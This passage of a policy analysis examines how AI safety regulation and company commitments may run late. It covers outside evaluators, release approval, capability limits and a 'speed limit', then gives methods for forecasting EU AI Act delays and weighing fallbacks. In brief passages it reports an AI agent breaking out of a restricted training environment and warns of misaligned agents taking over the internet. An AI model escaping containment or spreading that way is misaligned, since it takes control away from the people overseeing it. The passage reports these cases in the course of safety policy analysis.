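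Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. State laws would then remain in force as a fallback if Congress or a federal agency ran late. A federal law that overrode state laws before its own rules were ready could leave a period with neither in force.

But publication helps only if someone acts on it. A company could report that its models pose a high risk and release them anyway. Version 3.0 allows this, as long as Anthropic explains its reasons.

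### Mandatory outside testing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

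Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The White House has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026.

An early outside assessment shows how much weaker a voluntary arrangement can be. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

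METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. That is more than most companies have allowed, but outsiders must largely take the conclusions on trust. A law could let a regulator see the full evidence without publishing it, and could also cover developers that would never invite evaluators.

### Approval before release

In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay setting out the proposal, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, because they move so slowly. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He warned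 that biological risks and serious risks from autonomous AI might arrive soon.

So his plan assumes that a slow process will finish before a fast one. It also depends on documents that don't exist yet, a common cause of delay elsewhere. An agency would need tests that show whether a model is too dangerous to release, but Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that nobody can yet define a clear pass mark. Even if Congress set a date for the approval system, the agency might have no reliable way to run it by then.

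A company can hold back its own model even if the law is late. Scientific American describes Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly because it was so good at finding software flaws. But that decision doesn't stop a less careful developer from releasing a similar model.

Williams and Freund had argued earlier in the year that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic had to push harder for regulation. If competition makes a lone pause useless, the obvious remedy is rules for everyone. The company has since pushed harder, which partly answers the criticism, but it weakened its policy before any law was in place to replace it.

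### Agreed limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

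This is another if-then commitment, but shared between companies. It faces unclear thresholds and competitors that don't take part, two of the problems Anthropic described in February.

OpenAI's answer to the first problem is a measure called perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It shows how well a model predicts text. For each word or piece of a word, one takes the probability the model gave to what actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average:

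- Suppose a model gives the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
- The loss is (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) ÷ 3 = 1.39.
- The perplexity is *e*<sup>1.39</sup>, or about 4.

The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random between four words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set limit. Unlike a judgment about biological weapons, perplexity is a number that an outsider with access to the model could check, if everyone used the same text and method.

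Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. But he argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It measures a model after the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture.

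These objections are serious, because a company could stay within the limit while its models became far more dangerous. Pachocki had suggested using loss alongside other measurements, which might help. But the more measurements an agreement includes, the more it depends on the kind of judgments that Anthropic found hard to make.

OpenAI has said less about the problem of competitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. It also has no date, so by the definition used for the other promises here, it is not yet a commitment that could be late.

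### Amodei's plan to slow development

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, including outside evaluators and a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version without waiting for a law. Its waiting period is 14 days and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, so the voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

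OpenAI paused too. In September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment used for training, the company stopped both training and testing its strongest models. It said this had "a real competitive cost". A company can evidently sometimes delay on its own despite competition, but a few weeks is much less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to have to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability.

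Amodei relies on governments for a delay that long. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He also wants the US to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

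Some critics don't want AI companies to lead this effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, whatever its motives. A public body could set the limit more impartially, but the strategy would then depend even more on a government acting in time.

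In September 2026, Amodei worried that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, by infecting computers on a massive scale. The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the main bills in Congress to his plan, but even if it passed quickly, most of its measures would not start until about December 2028, some 15 months after that period ends.

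## What should a planner assume about a promised rule?

A planner should estimate the chance that a promised date will hold and decide in advance what to do if it slips. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for listed areas, such as hiring, are due to start on 2 December 2027. A reasonable estimate is a 55% chance that they start on time, and around a 22% chance that the standards and authorities behind them are also ready that day.

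### Estimating the chance for one date

The best starting point is the record for start dates written into law, which supports a rate of about 61% on time. To adjust it, it helps to convert the percentage into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.61 ÷ 0.39 = 1.56. Each relevant feature of the new case then multiplies the odds by a number above or below 1:

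- The duties depend on technical standards, which were ready in only one of ten areas in October 2026. Late standards were a stated reason for the first postponement, so this feature halves the odds, to 0.78.
- Legislators chose the new date knowing how late the standards were, and they rejected a flexible start tied to the standards' readiness. This raises the odds by half, to 1.17.

Odds of 1.17 correspond to a probability of 1.17 ÷ 2.17 = 54%, rounded to 55%. The multipliers are judgments. Cutting the odds to a third because of the missing standards would give 44%, while cutting them to three quarters would give 64%. The estimate assumes that nobody has formally proposed a second postponement.

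A planner should adjust the base rate only for features that set the case apart from the others in the record. For example, the EU would have to pass a new law to move the date, which makes a delay harder. But most start dates in the record face a similar obstacle, so the 61% already reflects it.

The same record helps divide up the other 45%. Six of the 16 start dates slipped, four of them by less than a year if Colorado's and New York's laws begin on 1 January 2027 as planned. Legislators diluted three of the six late duties but only one of the ten that started on time. Those proportions give the following estimates.

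| Outcome for the December 2027 duties | At today's strength | Diluted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| Up to a year late | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| More than a year late, or never | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| **Total** | **72%** | **28%** | **100%** |

The "diluted" column includes complete withdrawal. Lateness is measured from December 2027 because people are now planning around that date. The duties will be at least 16 months late compared with the date first promised.

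### When protection needs several pieces

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the EU postponed the dates for the high-risk duties so that standards, guidelines and national authorities would be in place before enforcement began. Anyone relying on those duties therefore needs all three to be ready.

If a law, a standard and an authority each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by a certain day, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

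The pieces are rarely independent. If one cause, such as an election, delays either all three or none, the joint chance is 50%. It could be zero if, for instance, one small team must prepare both the standard and the authority but has time to finish only one. The joint chance can never be higher than that of the least likely piece.

For this reason, it is better to estimate each piece on the assumption that the earlier ones are ready. For the high-risk duties, the estimates might be:

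- a 55% chance that the date holds
- a 50% chance that standards cover all the main requirements, if the date holds
- an 80% chance that a given country has an authority able to act, if the date holds and the standards are ready

Multiplying these gives 22%. The estimate for the standards is higher than the 26% that the record for supporting work suggests, because their drafters have had extra time and legislators are more likely to keep the date if the standards are nearly finished. The 80% is close to the share of EU states that had a national law implementing the NIS2 cybersecurity directive 17 months after its deadline. December 2027 is 28 months after the AI Act's deadline for naming authorities, but some of those authorities may still lack staff then.

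The duties could still do some good without all three pieces, because many firms would try to comply without a standard and an authority can act on an obvious violation.

Delays add up when one piece can't begin until another is complete. If three pieces are 3, 6 and 9 months late and people work on them at the same time, the total delay is 9 months. If each has to wait for the one before, it is 18 months. In Colorado, for example, enforcement of the AI law is on hold until a court rules on a motion from xAI, which xAI doesn't have to file until the attorney general has finished his rules.

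### Converting delay into AI progress

A rule that starts 16 months late will apply to AI systems that are 16 months more advanced. Dividing the delay by the doubling time of some measure of AI capability gives a rough estimate of how many times that measure will double during the delay.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on a set of tasks and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the agents' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Task length here is the time a human expert needs, which is used as a measure of difficulty, and AI agents often finish much faster.

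METR last updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart and reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. At that rate, the time horizon would double four times during a 16-month delay, so AI agents could handle tasks 16 times as long by the end of it.

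Other estimates of the doubling time give less growth:

| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's chart, according to Newsroom America | 4 months | 4.0 | 16 times |
| WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks | 4.8 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 7 months | 2.3 | 5 times |

The four-month figure probably describes recent models, since METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. *WeirdML time horizons* uses language models to estimate how long a human researcher would need for each task, and its error range is 3.8 to 5.8 months.

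METR's doubling time is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons are less certain, and could be 2.3 times too high or too low if there is a consistent error in the human times.

The main weakness is the choice of tasks. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's new tests include some tasks that need more judgment, and AI does worse on them. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and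 mathematics, but could not determine a precise growth rate.

Progress on real work may also be slower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the tasks they can do reliably are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation of METR's chart gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Anthropic has not published comparable data.

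Other evidence suggests a fixed doubling time is too cautious. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If a four-month doubling time shortened by the same factor, a 16-month delay would cover 7.6 doublings. This figure is only illustrative, because the index uses a different scale and covers one company.

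One doubling can also be a bigger step than another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units. Four doublings therefore don't mean 16 times the risk. The conversion is more useful for comparing delays, or for checking whether a safeguard designed for today's models would still work on the models available when the rule starts.

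The average delay can be misleading. Suppose that delays of up to a year average 6 months and longer ones average 18. With the chances estimated above, the high-risk duties would be 4.5 months late on average. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of 2.2 in that time. But calculating the growth for each outcome and then averaging gives a factor of 4.8. Most of that comes from the 15% chance of a long delay, in which the time horizon grows more than twentyfold. Anyone worried about very capable models should therefore pay most attention to the longest plausible delays.

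### When a fallback is worth its cost

A fallback is worth preparing when it costs less than the chance of slippage multiplied by the loss it would prevent:

cost < chance of slippage × loss prevented

Suppose a city council plans to buy software that ranks housing benefit applications. It could rely on the high-risk duties to make the developer test the software properly, or it could pay an outside auditor €30,000. If the duties slip and nobody tests the software, errors will cost residents and the council €150,000. The auditor would catch about half of those errors, preventing about €75,000 in losses.

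There is a 50% chance that the duties won't start on time and at today's strength, so the audit is worth 0.5 × €75,000 = €37,500. It costs €30,000, so the council should pay for it. If the chance of slippage were 30%, the audit would be worth €22,500 and the council should skip it. The break-even point is 40%. All the amounts are invented, but a council can work out its own break-even point without knowing the exact chance of slippage.

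A small chance of slippage can justify a fallback against a very large loss. For example, suppose spending €1 million would reduce the chance of a €10 billion disaster during the delay by one in 1,000. That reduction is worth €10 million if the rule slips, so the fallback pays for itself if the chance of slippage is above 10%. The exact slippage rate then hardly affects the decision. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the one-in-1,000 estimate, which nobody can measure well.

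The time needed to prepare a fallback also matters. The council could wait until late August 2027 to hire an auditor who needs three months, and by then it would know much more about whether the date will hold. A fallback that takes two years, such as training a team of independent evaluators, could no longer be ready by December 2027.

### Why compliance officers and safety planners should act differently

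A company's compliance officer should prepare for a rule to start on its legal date, while a safety planner should avoid relying on that date. This holds even if both put the chance of an on-time start at 55%, because the officer is worse off if the rule starts on time and the company isn't ready, and the planner is worse off if the rule is late and the plan depended on it.

The European Commission puts the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Suppose a firm at the top of that range sells one hiring tool. If the duties start on time and the firm isn't ready, it would lose €200,000 in sales while it catches up. At a 55% chance of an on-time start, the expected loss from not preparing is 0.55 × €200,000 = €110,000, nearly three times the cost of compliance. Even ignoring fines,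 the firm should prepare unless it thinks the chance of an on-time start is below about 20%. If the date slips, most of the work will still be useful later.

In 2026 a firm that bet on the postponement would have been right, but it could not have been sure until very late. The EU published the final text on 24 July, nine days before the original start date, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute. The details of a proposal can also change before it becomes law. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement that firms register systems in the listed areas that they judge not to be high-risk, but legislators kept it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains.

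Lewis Silkin advises companies not to let the later dates slow their preparations. Classifying systems, questioning suppliers and writing technical documentation all take time, and almost any version of the law would require them. It makes sense to start with this work and leave anything that depends on unfinished standards until later.

Lawyers give similar advice in Colorado. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* tells firms to assume that the start date of 1 January 2027 will hold. It reports that the attorney general does not plan to enforce the new law until he has finished writing its rules. A firm should therefore be ready on 1 January, but a group that helps rejected job applicants should not expect the state to act on their behalf that month.

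### Choosing a fallback

The main fallbacks differ in how soon they can start and whom they protect.

| Fallback | How soon it can start | Whom it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safeguards | When the company decides | People affected by that company's systems | The company can drop them, and rivals need not follow |
| Contracts | At the next purchase or renewal | Mainly the buyer | They bind only those who sign |
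| Insurance | When an insurer offers cover | The policyholder, and sometimes victims | It pays after the harm, up to a limit |
| Existing law | Now | People who can prove a legal wrong | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
| New laws that need no unfinished documents | Often within months | Everyone the law covers | Legislators may have to settle for simpler duties |

Internal safeguards and contracts suit an organisation that controls or is buying an AI system. An employer could refuse to buy a hiring tool unless the developer tests it for discrimination, shares the results and agrees to fix any faults. The contract could also copy duties from the AI Act and apply them earlier. But a rejected applicant usually can't enforce a contract between the employer and the developer.

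Insurance can encourage prevention if insurers charge less for well-tested systems. But insurers need past claims to set prices, and there are few for new kinds of AI.

Existing law is the easiest fallback because it is already written. Victims still have to find out what happened and bring a case, so campaign groups could help them obtain evidence while waiting for the promised rule.

None of the first three fallbacks stops a careless rival from releasing a dangerous model, and existing law mostly applies after the harm is done. A planner worried about severe risks therefore also needs new laws, preferably ones that, like China's labelling rules and California's frontier law, don't depend on an unfinished document.

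Legislators could apply the same idea to harder subjects by splitting a duty in two. For example, they could require firms, from a fixed date, to test a hiring tool and publish the results, then add a minimum score once the standard is ready. The first part would give people some protection, and the published results would help the experts writing the standard.

### Does expecting delay cause delay?

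One objection to this method is that forecasts of delay may be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect a deadline to move have less reason to prepare for it.

Planning openly for delay can make delay more likely, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose it raises the chance of delay from 45% to 50%, and that fallbacks would prevent half the loss. Without open planning or fallbacks, the expected loss is 45% of the full loss. With both, it is 50% × 50% = 25%, plus the cost of the fallbacks. Planning openly is therefore better if the fallbacks cost less than 20% of the full loss.

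The choice of fallback can reduce the risk further. An audit or better record keeping also prepares a firm for the legal duty, which weakens the case for postponing it, while lobbying for an exemption strengthens that case.

A warning can also prevent delay if it comes early enough to act on. In 2025, the European standards bodies warned governments that their work would be late, and a month later the bodies adopted measures to speed it up. An optimistic forecast might have kept up the pressure on companies, but it would have hidden the need for those measures.

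Officials have more reason than outsiders to be careful about predicting a delay in public, because companies may take a minister's guess as a sign of what the government will do. A government can reasonably insist on the legal date in public while preparing for a delay, as long as it doesn't hide known problems with the standards.

### Signs that should change the estimate

Several events before December 2027 should change the 55% estimate. The new figures in the table are judgments, and each assumes that nothing else important has happened.

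| Sign | When to check | New chance of an on-time start |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission formally proposes another postponement | Any time | 15% |
| The Commission lets its request for the standards expire without extending or replacing it | 28 February 2027 | 45% |
| The Commission starts writing its own specifications to replace late standards | Any time | 65% |
| The Official Journal lists standards for all ten areas | End of August 2027 | 80% |
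| Nobody has proposed another postponement | End of August 2027 | 85% |
| Companies ask for more time | Any time | 55% |

The first and fifth rows constrain today's estimate, which has to equal the average of the planner's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the estimate will be 15% with a proposal and 85% without one, today's 55% implies about a 43% chance that someone makes a proposal by the end of August. A planner who thinks 43% is too high should raise the 55%.

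The EU took about eight months to pass the first postponement. At that pace, it would need to propose a second one by the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before the duties start. But legislators can move faster when they only want to change a date. Colorado's 2025 postponement went from introduction to signature within about a week. If the EU has proposed nothing by April 2027, a second postponement would be less likely but still possible.

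Official meetings are weaker evidence of whether a deadline will hold. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed enforcement priorities and checks on AI products on 17 September 2026. Authorities need to discuss these subjects whether or not the high-risk date moves, because other parts of the EU AI Act already apply.

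A safety planner should also watch the pace of AI progress. If METR's doubling time fell from four months to three, a year's delay would span four doublings instead of three. That might make a fallback worth preparing when it wasn't before, even if the chance of delay stayed the same.
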